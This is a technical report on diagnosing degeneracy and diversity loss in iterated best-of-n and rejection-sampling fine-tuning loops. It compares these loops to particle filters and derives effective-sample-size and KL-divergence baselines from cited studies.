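# Diagnosing degeneracy in iterated best-of-n and rejection-sampling alignment loops

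## What the loop does and how it resembles a particle filter

Language models can generate part of their own training data. In each round of the loop, a developer samples several of the model's answers to each prompt, scores them and trains the model on the good ones. The retrained model then generates the answers for the next round. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers to each prompt, the selection rule is best-of-n. Keeping every answer above a certain score, or every correct answer, is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers have used such loops to improve translations, to make assistants more helpful and less harmful, and to teach models mathematics and programming.

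After several rounds of the loop, a model's answers to a prompt can become so alike that selecting among them by score makes little difference. Statisticians have long known a similar problem in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of methods that represent a probability distribution by a population of weighted random samples and update that population step by step. They call it degeneracy when the population has in effect shrunk to a few members, and they have ways to measure it and restore variety. How much of this applies to language models depends on how closely the loop resembles SMC.

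### One round, step by step

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) illustrate one of the simplest versions of a round with a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. The problem is to find how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at 12 dollars an hour. They took a model already trained on human-written solutions and sampled 100 answers to every training question. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely words, to 0.7 so that repeated draws differed.

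The verifier then scores or checks each answer. Here it was an answer key and a program that re-ran the arithmetic. Other loops use software tests or a reward model, which is a second network that learns from human comparisons which answers people prefer. Five solutions to the babysitting problem show what can pass. Two calculate a wage of 0.2 dollars a minute and multiply it by 50, with the factors in opposite order. Another converts 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour, and the other two do the whole calculation in one line, one with brackets and one without. All five reach 10 dollars. One mislabels the 0.2 dollars as an hourly wage, but it passed because its numbers were right.

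Yuan and colleagues kept one correct answer for each distinct list of equations, added the human-written solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum of log p(answer | prompt) over the kept answers, and does not use the rejected ones. For LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, an average of 53.3 of the 100 answers to each question were correct, but only 5.25 of those were distinct, or about one in ten (calculated here from their averages). Training with the duplicates included gave similar accuracy but took much longer, so the number of kept answers is a poor measure of how much the model can learn from them.

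Yuan and colleagues stopped after one round. The argument for more rounds is that drawing more answers within a round has diminishing returns. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) show that if rewards lie in a range of width B, the expected reward of the best of n answers exceeds the average reward by at most B√(log n / 2). Going from 8 answers to 64 therefore raises this limit by only about 41 per cent (again a calculation made here). Retraining shifts the average itself, and the next batch starts from the new average. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their larger model scored 40.3 per cent after one round with three times the usual number of answers per problem, slightly below the 41 per cent it reached after two ordinary rounds and the 41.9 per cent after three.

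### How the versions differ

Four design choices affect what a diagnostic can detect, and the first is the selection rule. A threshold keeps every answer that scores high enough, so an easy question may supply dozens and a hard one none. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 or 64 solutions per problem and kept at most ten, so that easy questions would not dominate the training set. Best-of-n keeps the top-scoring answer to each prompt, even if it is poor. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) treat best-of-n as a threshold too, set at a fixed quantile of the rewards just sampled. When a verifier only marks answers right or wrong, many tie for the top score. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) keep all the tied answers, which makes best-of-n nearly the same as a threshold.

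Each round of training can start from the last checkpoint, which is the model the previous round produced, or from the reference model, which is the model before the first round. Restarting from the reference model does not remove the influence of earlier rounds, because the latest model still wrote the training answers, but it does seem to limit side effects. When Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems, both models did about equally well on the benchmark they were trained for, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training set.

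Developers must also decide what to do with old data. Gulcehre and colleagues keep the original human translations in every training mixture, partly to guard against model collapse, the decay of models that train on their own output. None of the published algorithms discussed here adds the model's answers from one round to the next round's training set, so those answers affect later rounds only through the model trained on them. Prompts can stay fixed or change from round to round. Fixed prompts let developers follow the answers to one question over time, but they also make overfitting more likely. A developer who uses fresh prompts each round has to set some aside and repeat them in every round to follow answers in the same way.

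The best-known versions combine these choices as follows.

- **STaR.** Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took one answer per question by always choosing the likeliest next word, kept it if the final result was right, retried failures with the correct result as a hint, and retrained the original model on each round's new set.
- **RFT**, the method of Yuan and colleagues, is a single round with a correctness check on fixed questions, and it trains the pretrained model on human and sampled solutions together.
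- **ReST**, from Gulcehre and colleagues, draws its prompts from a fixed dataset and makes several training passes over each batch of answers, with a rising reward threshold, continuing from the latest model.
- **RAFT**, from Dong and colleagues, applies best-of-n to a new batch of prompts each round and also continues from the latest model.
- **ReST-EM**, the variant of Singh and colleagues, uses a right-or-wrong check on fixed problems, leaves out the human solutions and restarts from the reference model.

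Unlike the other methods, STaR has only one answer per question, so it has no population of answers to a prompt. Any variety in its training set is between questions.

### Weight, resample, move

A particle filter is the original form of SMC and dates from the early 1990s. Suppose a boat is somewhere in fog and its crew receives a rough position reading every minute. The filter starts with, say, a thousand guesses about where the boat is, called particles. When a reading arrives, the filter weights each particle by how well it agrees with the reading. It then resamples by drawing a thousand particles from the old thousand, with replacement and in proportion to weight, so that good guesses appear several times and bad ones mostly vanish. Finally, it moves each particle by the boat's likely course and speed plus a random amount, which separates the identical copies. The filter repeats these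 steps with each new reading.

The general method, as Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, set it out, works through a series of target distributions, which are the distributions that the samples should represent at each step. Write γ for a target up to a constant factor, and q for the distribution from which the filter draws its moves. A particle that followed the path x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and then moved to xₜ receives the weight

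γₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) / [γₜ₋₁(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)],

and dividing each weight by the sum of all of them makes them add up to one. The denominator corrects for how the particle came about. In the fog, if the filter moves its guesses by the same rule of motion that the target assumes, most of the expression cancels and the weight is just the probability of the new reading given the guess.

Without resampling, the weights multiply from step to step, and one particle soon has nearly all the weight. In a five-particle example by Naesseth and colleagues, this happened within six steps. With resampling, the weights stayed much more even, but a different defect appeared: all five surviving paths began with the same particle.

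### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Let pₜ(y | x) be the probability that the model in round t gives answer y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be a non-negative reward. In Singh and colleagues' derivation of their loop, the scoring step defines a new distribution proportional to r(x, y) · pₜ(y | x), and the training step fits the model to it. Scoring is therefore a weighting step in the SMC sense, with the current model supplying the samples and the reward supplying the weights. If every fit were exact, t rounds would produce a distribution proportional to r(x, y)ᵗ · p₀(y | x), where p₀ is the reference model. This report derives that result by repeating their step. The distributions for successive values of t are the loop's series of targets.

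In the boat example, each particle grows longer with every reading, whereas each round of the loop produces complete answers. The loop is closer to likelihood tempering, a variant that Naesseth and colleagues also describe, in which each particle is a complete candidate and the filter raises the weight function to a power that increases from 0 to 1. Unlike that variant, the loop has no rule that stops the power at 1.

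| Particle filter | Loop |
|---|---|
| Particle | One sampled answer to a prompt |
| Weight | Reward, or 1 and 0 for right and wrong |
| Resampling | Selecting answers for the training set |
| Move step | Sampling afresh from the retrained model |
| Target distribution | The current model's distribution, reweighted by reward |

The analogy is weakest at the last step of the cycle. Resampling makes exact copies, whereas a retrained model writes new text. An answer that selection removed can reappear in the next round, because fine-tuning lowers the probability of a text without bringing it to zero. Counting which answers survive selection can therefore overstate what the model has lost. Retraining can also add variety. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained on pooled solutions from four models solved unseen test questions by more different calculations than models trained only on human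 solutions. *ReST-RL* (2025) is closer to a particle filter, since it selects promising beginnings of solutions by reward and samples new continuations.

Training on some prompts can also improve the model's answers to others, whereas a particle filter tracking one boat does not improve a separate filter tracking another. Singh and colleagues, for example, found that training on MATH also improved their models on GSM8K. When all sampled answers to a question are wrong, its population is dead in SMC terms, but progress on other questions may enable the model to solve it later. However, Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems because failed questions gave no direct training signal, so they added the hints.

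Best-of-n selects the top answer instead of resampling in proportion to weight, so the theory that justifies sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) estimates does not automatically apply to its output.

The loop and SMC also differ in purpose. SMC is meant to represent a distribution faithfully, including its less likely regions, whereas a developer running the loop may want the distribution to concentrate. Dong and colleagues show that for a model powerful enough to reach the maximum reward on every prompt, the ideal solution puts all probability on the single best answer. A model that always gives the same correct solution is good enough for someone who asks what Weng earned, but it is bad for the next round of training.

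### Three things called collapse

The word collapse covers three different events, and a loop can suffer one without the others.

Weight degeneracy occurs when a few samples within a single round carry almost all the weight. If only one of 100 answers to the babysitting question were correct, the training set would contain only that answer to the question. The standard measure of weight degeneracy is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted samples equivalent to the weighted set.

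Path degeneracy builds up over repeated selection, until all current samples descend from very few early ones. This can happen even when the weights stay fairly even. Ancestry can be traced in a particle filter because every particle has a parent. It is harder to define in the loop, where each new answer comes from a model trained on thousands of kept answers.

Diversity collapse occurs when a model's answers narrow more than selection for the reward requires. Sample weights alone do not reveal it. In data from Yuan and colleagues, a 33-billion-parameter model answered an average training question correctly 88.7 times out of 100, far more often than the 7-billion-parameter model. When weights depend only on whether an answer is correct, more correct answers mean that more samples share the weight, so the larger model did better by that measure. But it produced only 2.78 distinct solutions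 per question, about half as many as the smaller model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the training questions. At a temperature of 1.0, the larger model produced 4.77 distinct solutions per question, with 82.4 correct answers, so it could still produce some of the missing variety.

A diagnosis has to distinguish wanted concentration from accidental loss. The loop is meant to remove wrong answers to the babysitting problem. But if four of the five correct solutions also disappear, the reward doesn't explain the loss, because the verifier scored all five alike. The cause may be drift, the random loss of variants that comes from learning from a finite sample. Such losses can hinder later training. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on accepted answers made rapid progress at first but quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next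 word is. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also uses rejected answers, eventually overtook it. They attribute this to the reduced exploration.

Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that some narrowing is avoidable. They measured variety as the average share of distinct words in fixed-length stretches of text, which was 0.597 before the loop began. Best-of-8 at a temperature of 0.7 lowered this share to 0.581 and reached an average reward of 2.198. Best-of-32 at a temperature of 1.0 needed four times as many samples per prompt, but it raised the share above its starting value, to 0.611, and reached an average reward of 2.294. The first run's loss of variety was therefore not necessary for its gain in reward. However, because the word counts cover a whole test set, they cannot show whether the answers to any single prompt became more alike.

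## How much narrowing the selection itself should cause

To tell accidental loss from wanted concentration, a developer must know how much narrowing the selection would cause by itself. A useful baseline is an ideal loop, in which the developer samples unlimited answers to every prompt and training exactly reproduces the distribution of the kept answers. This loop cannot drift, but verifier faults still affect it because it selects answers by whatever reward they receive. For the common selection rules, short formulas describe how the loop changes the distribution of answers to a single prompt.

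### One round of best-of-n

Suppose a reward model gives every possible answer to a prompt a different score. Let u be an answer's quantile, which is the probability that a fresh answer from the same model scores no higher. An answer at u = 0.9 is as good as or better than 90 per cent of the model's output. The quantiles of random answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lies below a given u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of this expression,

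n · uⁿ⁻¹,

is the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at quantile u. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, obtain the same factor as a special case of a formula that also covers ties.

With n = 4, selection multiplies the probability of the very best answers by 4, of a median answer by 0.5, and of the worst answers by close to zero. Answers from the worse half of the model's output make up only one sixteenth of what the developer keeps. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every reward would not change which answers are kept.

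The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how far selection has moved the distribution. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers from the new distribution. Here that average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and log u averages −1/n among selected answers. The result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 nats.

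Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that every individual answer has negligible probability, but some prompts have very few likely answers. If a model gives just two answers, equally often, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent answers are identical, which is tiny for a long essay but can be large for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, on "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above their tighter bound even at n of about 20. Their replacement estimate for such cases uses only n and the reference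 model's probability of the selected answer.

### Several rounds of best-of-n

Sessa and colleagues point out that k ideal rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single best-of-N from the reference model, with N = nᵏ. After one round, a share uⁿ of the new model's answers scores no higher than the old model's answer at quantile u. The next round raises that share to the power n again, giving u to the power n². Five rounds of best-of-4 therefore use 20 samples per prompt in total but select as strictly as best-of-1,024.

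The same density also gives the effective sample size (ESS) measured against the reference model. Imagine drawing many answers from the reference model and weighting each by N · uᴺ⁻¹, so that together they represent the selected distribution. These weights average 1, so the ESS as a fraction of the number of draws is one over the average squared weight, or

(2N − 1)/N².

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance. Adding 1 to that divergence gives the average squared weight, so the ESS fraction can be higher than the formula's value but not lower. The best-of-4 values below are this report's own calculations from these formulas.

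| Rounds | Equivalent N | KL from reference model (nats) | ESS fraction | Half of the answers come from the reference model's top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 16% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 0.78% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.20% | 0.07% |

After the first round, each round adds close to log 4, or about 1.4 nats, and cuts the ESS fraction to roughly a quarter. By the fifth round, a thousand reweighted answers from the reference model have an effective sample size of about two. A loop that works perfectly produces these figures, so a steadily rising KL and a tiny ESS against the reference model are not symptoms of a fault. They also don't mean that the model has only a few answers left. The top 0.07 per cent of the stories a model could write may still include an enormous number, whereas the top 0.07 per cent of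 its answers to a factual question may be a single sentence.

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated selection on a summarization model. They trained it to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a recent version of itself, updated that version every 1,000 steps, and compared the results with single-stage imitation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The single-stage runs stopped improving, while the repeated runs continued to gain reward. At a given KL, both kinds of run had essentially the same reward. But their training objective differs from plain fine-tuning on kept answers, so an ordinary loop may follow the predicted path less closely.

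Compounding also makes errors in the reward model more dangerous. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used best-of-N with an imperfect reward model on GSM8K. Accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, because the highest-scoring answers increasingly included ones the reward model had overrated. A loop could pass the same turning point after a few rounds, even if each round chooses among at most four answers. Huang et al.'s theory depends on a quantity they call coverage, which is exactly one over the ESS fraction. Coverage is about 2.3 after one ideal round of best-of-4 and 512 after five. In the worst case, the true reward lost to the reward model's errors grows with the square root of coverage.

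### Softer selection and where it leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a softer rule than best-of-n, modelled on image generators that show a user several pictures and let the user pick one. In each round, the current model produces K outputs, and the user picks output i with probability

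exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)],

where rᵢ is its reward. The next model trains only on the picks. One round multiplies the probability of any output by at most K, so a small K limits how fast the distribution can change.

As K grows, the multiplier approaches exp(r) divided by its average over the current model's outputs. In that limit, t rounds give

pₜ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(t · r(y)),

where p₀ is the reference model. This is the earlier result for reward-weighted loops, with exp(r) as the weight. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, it gains on the other by a factor of 2.7 per round and 148 over five rounds.

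Ferbach and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model p₀, and its optimal solution is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). So t rounds of the loop have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. The effective KL penalty weakens with every round, even if the developer changes no settings.

How well the limit approximates a real round depends on K. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same rule with a temperature λ that divides the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the limit and the result of one round is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With eight candidates, this bound is 0.034 nats at λ = 1 but nearly 700 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful (both figures are calculated here). Ordinary best-of-n corresponds to λ approaching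 zero, so its baseline should be the density N · uᴺ⁻¹ rather than the exponential formula.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the gain in each round depends on how much the rewards vary. If r* is the highest reward the model can reach, then

E[exp(r)] after the round ≥ E[exp(r)] before it + ((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*),

with the variance taken before the round. Suppose half of a model's answers have reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and the user picks from four. The lemma guarantees that at least 62 per cent of the next model's answers have reward 1, and the exact share in an ideal loop is 68 per cent (also calculated here). If all answers have the same reward, selection has nothing to work with and the gain is zero.

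The average reward cannot rise forever, so the variance must shrink towards zero. The theory therefore predicts that the reward will level off as the loop's answers come to score alike. If the reward levels off while scores still vary widely, selection can still favour better answers, so the problem is more likely to be in the training step. This diagnostic is this report's inference from the lemma and has not been tested on language models.

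### Answers with equal rewards

If the reference model gives some probability to answers with the highest reward, the loop of Ferbach and colleagues converges to the reference distribution restricted to those answers, and all lower-scoring answers disappear. But within each round, the factor that multiplies an answer's probability depends only on its reward, so an ideal loop preserves the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers. Suppose the reference model solves the babysitting problem by wage per minute four times as often as by converting minutes to hours. If both solutions earn the same reward, the ratio stays four to one however many rounds the loop runs.

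This is the most useful part of the baseline because it gives a test that does not depend on how long the loop has run. If the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers change, the reward did not cause the change. For the test to work, the verifier must give those answers the same score, and several common practices violate that condition.

The way a pipeline handles ties affects how much narrowing to expect. Random tie-breaking preserves the ratios between equally good answers, but a fixed preference, such as one for shorter answers, acts as a hidden reward. If a model gives two equally good answers equally often, best-of-4 with a fixed preference picks the favoured one 15 times out of 16 in a single round. A reward model that scores one wording slightly higher has the same effect, since best-of-n uses only the ranking. Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, raises the share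 of rare solutions in the training set, so constant ratios are the wrong baseline for their method.

A reward can also favour a group of outputs without anyone intending it. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, using a classifier's confidence in its label as the reward, whatever the label was. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Comparing the average reward of each class would have pointed to this cause, which someone tracking only the proportions might have mistaken for drift.

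Two extensions from 2025 deal with less reliable rewards. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let raters disagree with one another and with themselves. The loop still converges to the reference distribution restricted to the best answers, with "best" now defined by an average over raters. But they also show that if some answers score just below the top, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can move the limit to an entirely different set of answers, although mixing in enough reference data can prevent this. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider malicious users who choose by a reward of their own. The true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative,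 the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise and may oscillate.

### Right-or-wrong verifiers

The baseline is especially simple when the verifier only accepts or rejects, as in many loops for mathematics and programming. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that draws answers until one passes a threshold. Its output follows the reference distribution restricted to passing answers, with each answer's probability divided by the pass rate. Keeping every passing answer to a prompt produces the same distribution. The KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/pass rate), and the ESS fraction equals the pass rate because all accepted answers have equal weight.

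With a right-or-wrong reward, one ideal round of rejection sampling leaves only passing answers to the prompt, so a second round rejects nothing and leaves the distribution unchanged. Best-of-n takes slightly longer, because it keeps a wrong answer when all n are wrong. If the pass rate starts at 30 per cent, one ideal round of best-of-4 raises it to 76 per cent and a second to 99.7 per cent (calculated here). The divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, after any number of rounds. The general formula would give 5.9 nats after five rounds, so a developer who used it here would attribute far too much narrowing to selection.

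Any later narrowing among correct answers must therefore come from finite samples, training or verifier errors. Real loops do not reach a perfect pass rate in one round, but slow progress alone does not cause such narrowing. If training moves the model only halfway, to an even mixture of its old distribution and the ideal one, some wrong answers remain, but the correct answers keep their relative frequencies because these are the same in both distributions.

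This argument also gives a way to measure the excess. If all of the current model's answers to a prompt pass, then

KL(current model from reference model) − log(1/pass rate) = KL(current model from ideal loop),

where the pass rate is the reference model's. The identity follows from the definition of KL divergence. For example, suppose the reference model gives each of five correct solutions to the babysitting problem with probability 0.1 and is wrong the other half of the time. The ideal loop gives each solution a probability of 0.2, at a divergence of 0.69 nats. If four of the solutions vanish, the divergence is 2.30 nats, and the excess of 1.61 nats is exactly log 5. Like the example, this measure is derived here, and it is untested on language models. It would also count harmless changes, such as a model settling on one layout for all its solutions, so a large excess is a reason to read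 the answers before deciding that the model has lost anything of value.

The three possible causes have different effects. Drift has no consistent direction, so if a developer repeats the loop with new random samples, different solutions should disappear each time. Training can favour the same solutions every time, such as those that were already the most common or the easiest to learn.

The effect of verifier errors depends on whether they are consistent. If an answer checker always rejects a certain way of writing fractions, an ideal loop removes those solutions in the first round and changes nothing afterwards. If the verifier is inconsistent, like a test suite that sometimes times out, the loop keeps removing correct solutions in later rounds. For example, if the verifier accepts one kind of correct solution 80 per cent of the time and another kind of correct solution every time, the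 ratio of the first kind to the second falls by a fifth each round. After ten rounds, the ratio is about 11 per cent of its starting value (calculated here).

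## Measuring effective sample size in each round

The ideal loop draws unlimited answers. A real one may draw eight or a hundred per prompt, and a few of these can carry most of the weight. The effective sample size (ESS) converts that unevenness into a number of answers. For N samples with weights w₁, …, w_N, it is

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²).

If the weights add up to one, the effective sample size (ESS) is one over the sum of their squares. The ESS is N when all N weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight.

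Suppose three of eight answers to a prompt have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other five have weights of 0.04 each. The squared weights add up to 0.308, so the ESS is 1/0.308, or about 3.2 equally weighted answers.

### The variance behind the formula

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, credits effective sample size to a 1992 technical report by Kong and a 1994 paper by Kong, Liu and Wong on missing data in Bayesian statistics. It also cites Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. In all these settings, someone wants an average over one population but has samples from another, and uses weights to correct the mismatch.

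The weights make the average noisier. For independent samples of a quantity g, an ordinary average of N samples has variance Var(g)/N. A weighted average has variance of about Var(g) times the sum of the squared normalised weights, which is Var(g)/ESS. In the example, the typical error is about 1.6 times the error from eight equally weighted answers (calculated here).

Huang and colleagues point out that the approximation requires g and the weights to be only weakly related. Loops often break this condition because their weights come from the reward, and many things a developer wants to average, such as correctness or length, vary with it. The ESS is also the same for every g, although the true loss of precision differs from one quantity to another, so it is best read as a rule of thumb about the weights.

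### How high it should be

Resampling evens out the weights but adds randomness, so many SMC algorithms resample only when the ESS falls below a set fraction of N. Huggins and Roy (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling*, report a theorem by Whiteley, Lee and Heine that justifies this rule. If the algorithm resamples often enough to keep the ESS at or above ζN at every step, its error bounds match those of a filter with only ζN particles that resamples at every step. Under the theorem's regularity conditions, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of ζN and does not grow with the number of steps.

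With 1,000 particles and an ESS that never drops below 500, the theorem gives the same guarantee as for 500 particles. If the minimum ESS is 100 instead, the error bound is 2.2 times as large (calculated here). The theorem gives an error bound for each threshold but does not determine which threshold to use. The usual threshold for resampling, N/2, is a convention, and *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as a common practical setting. An alignment loop selects answers in every round regardless of the ESS, so N/2 could serve there only as a warning level. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm resamples particles in proportion to their weights and then moves them by a known rule, so it does not cover retraining a model on the selected answers.

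Huggins and Roy argue that the ordinary ESS is not strict enough when the aim is to draw samples from the particles instead of computing averages. They define a family of measures, of which the ordinary ESS is one member and the strictest is

∞-ESS = 1 / (largest normalised weight).

In the eight-answer example, the ∞-ESS is 2 because the top answer has half the weight. The two measures can differ by much more. If one answer has a weight of 0.3 and seventy others have 0.01 each, the ESS is 10.3 but the ∞-ESS is only 3.3 (calculated here). A low ∞-ESS means that draws from the population will often return the same answer, but the ordinary ESS can still be high if many other answers have small weights. The ∞-ESS therefore seems the better choice when a developer draws training examples in proportion to weight, though this is an inference from the theory, untested on language models. When all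 nonzero weights are equal, as with a right-or-wrong verifier, both measures give the same number.

### Within a prompt, from reward weights

The most direct way to use the ESS in a loop is to weight each sampled answer to a prompt by its reward and compute the ESS before selecting any answers. With a right-or-wrong verifier, this only restates the pass rate. If no answer passes, the formula divides zero by zero, and the sensible value to record is zero.

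Graded rewards make the ESS more informative, but they also make it depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the scores themselves as weights, the ESS is 3.3. Adding 10 to every score raises it to almost 4, although the answers and their ranking have not changed. The zero point of most reward models is arbitrary, so an ESS from raw scores means little. Exponential weights, exp(r), give an ESS of 2.1 with or without the added 10, but doubling every score lowers it to 1.3.

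The weights should instead match the rule the loop uses to select answers. For a threshold, they are 1 above it and 0 below. For the softer rule in which a user picks one of several outputs, they are exp(r). Best-of-n keeps a single answer, so its ESS within a prompt is always 1, whether or not the loop is degenerating. The ESS fractions derived earlier for ideal best-of-n are more useful there.

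Published values for language models come from SMC at decoding time, when the particles are several unfinished answers to the same prompt. Luo and colleagues apply SMC to masked diffusion models, which start with every word blank and fill in some of them at each step. Each particle's weight is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the words it filled in. The algorithm checks the ESS once per block of text and resamples if it is below half the number of particles. With four particles and the open model LLaDA-1.5, the final ESS was 2.79 on GSM8K, 3.52 on MATH, 2.65 on HumanEval and 3.05 on MBPP, another programming benchmark.

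Luo and colleagues take these values as evidence that no single particle dominates. The most probable particle also changed between the start and end of 24 to 31 per cent of blocks, so the other particles were real competitors. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 52.1 per cent, though they ran the experiments only once. The weights reflect the model's confidence rather than a verifier's judgement, and the method involves no retraining, so the values show what a healthy ESS looks like among four particles within one generation but do not provide a target for a loop.

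### Across prompts, from accepted answers

A training set can also be uneven between prompts. Suppose a developer draws 32 answers to each of eight prompts and the verifier accepts 32, 32, 30, 24, 8, 2, 0 and 0 of them. If every accepted answer counts equally in training, these counts are the weights of the prompts. Their sum is 128 and the sum of their squares is 3,592, so the ESS is 128²/3,592, or about 4.6, equivalent to fewer than five equally represented prompts. This use of the ESS is proposed here and is untested on language models.

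Effective sample size measures a well-known imbalance in the accepted set. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that drawing the same number of answers to every prompt tilts this set towards easy prompts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, n draws give about n · p accepted answers.

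Their remedy is to draw more answers where few pass. Let G be the typical size of the gradient that an accepted answer to a prompt produces, where the gradient is the change that training would make to the model's parameters. The prompt's contribution to the noise in the overall gradient is then at most G²/(p · n). Minimising the total noise for a fixed number of draws gives

n ∝ G / √p.

If two problems have gradients of equal size G, one that the model solves a quarter of the time (p = 0.25) gets twice as many draws as one it always solves. A correction term reduces the allocation to almost nothing when p is close to zero, because some problems are too hard for the model or have a wrong answer key. The method estimates p and G from a pilot sample of answers to every prompt.

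Yao and colleagues tested the allocation on RAFT++, a version of the RAFT loop. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.4 to 39.6 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion, it rose only from 49.06 to 49.13 per cent, although training converged faster. They report that the smaller model trained two to four times as fast in update steps, a count that excludes the computation used for the pilot samples.

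Applied to the eight prompts above, with equal gradients and leaving out the two that never succeed, their basic rule would make the accepted counts proportional to √p instead of p, raising the ESS from 4.6 to 5.3. Capping accepted answers at ten per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, would also raise it to 5.3 without changing the sampling, but would discard 78 of the 128 accepted answers. The ESS can't exceed 6 with either approach, because two prompts have no accepted answers. These results are this report's own calculations.

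The ESS also depends on how the training loss combines answers. In the general form of their algorithm, Yao and colleagues average over the accepted answers to each prompt before averaging over prompts. The six solved prompts then have equal weight and the ESS is 6, although the prompt with two accepted answers gives a much noisier signal than the one with 32. A developer therefore has to use the loss as well as the file of accepted answers to compute the weights. Under best-of-n, every prompt supplies one answer, so the ESS always equals the number of prompts, even if many of those answers are wrong.

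### Between two versions of the model

The best-tested use of the ESS on language models concerns data that an older version of the model generated. Let μ be the version that produced an answer and π the version in training. The answer's importance weight is

w = π(answer | prompt) / μ(answer | prompt).

Old answers can be used in place of new ones if each is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old model. An answer that the current model is twice as likely to give counts double. The ratio is a product over the answer's tokens (words or word fragments), so in practice a program adds up the differences in log probability and exponentiates the sum.

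In a loop, all the weights equal 1 when training on a fresh batch begins, and they move apart with each model update. The weights also matter if a developer reuses answers from an earlier round. RAFT++ makes several updates per batch and already computes the ratios token by token, so adding the ESS would take almost no extra compute. The weights should compare the current model with the version that generated the batch, because if they compare it with the reference model, the ESS becomes tiny after a few rounds even in an ideal loop.

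Huang and colleagues study asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which one group of processors generates answers while another trains the model. This saves time, but the answers always come from a version several updates old. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of 10 updates and capped every importance weight at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among existing methods of masking or clipping weights. The ESS declined, then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the two versions rose sharply, and reward and test accuracy fell sharply. They saw the same sequence on GSM8K and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while stable runs kept a high ESS.

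Their method, VCPO, uses the ESS to set the size of each update. A common rule for large batches makes the learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size. Huang and colleagues replace the batch size with the ESS:

learning rate = normal rate × √(current ESS fraction / ESS fraction with fresh data).

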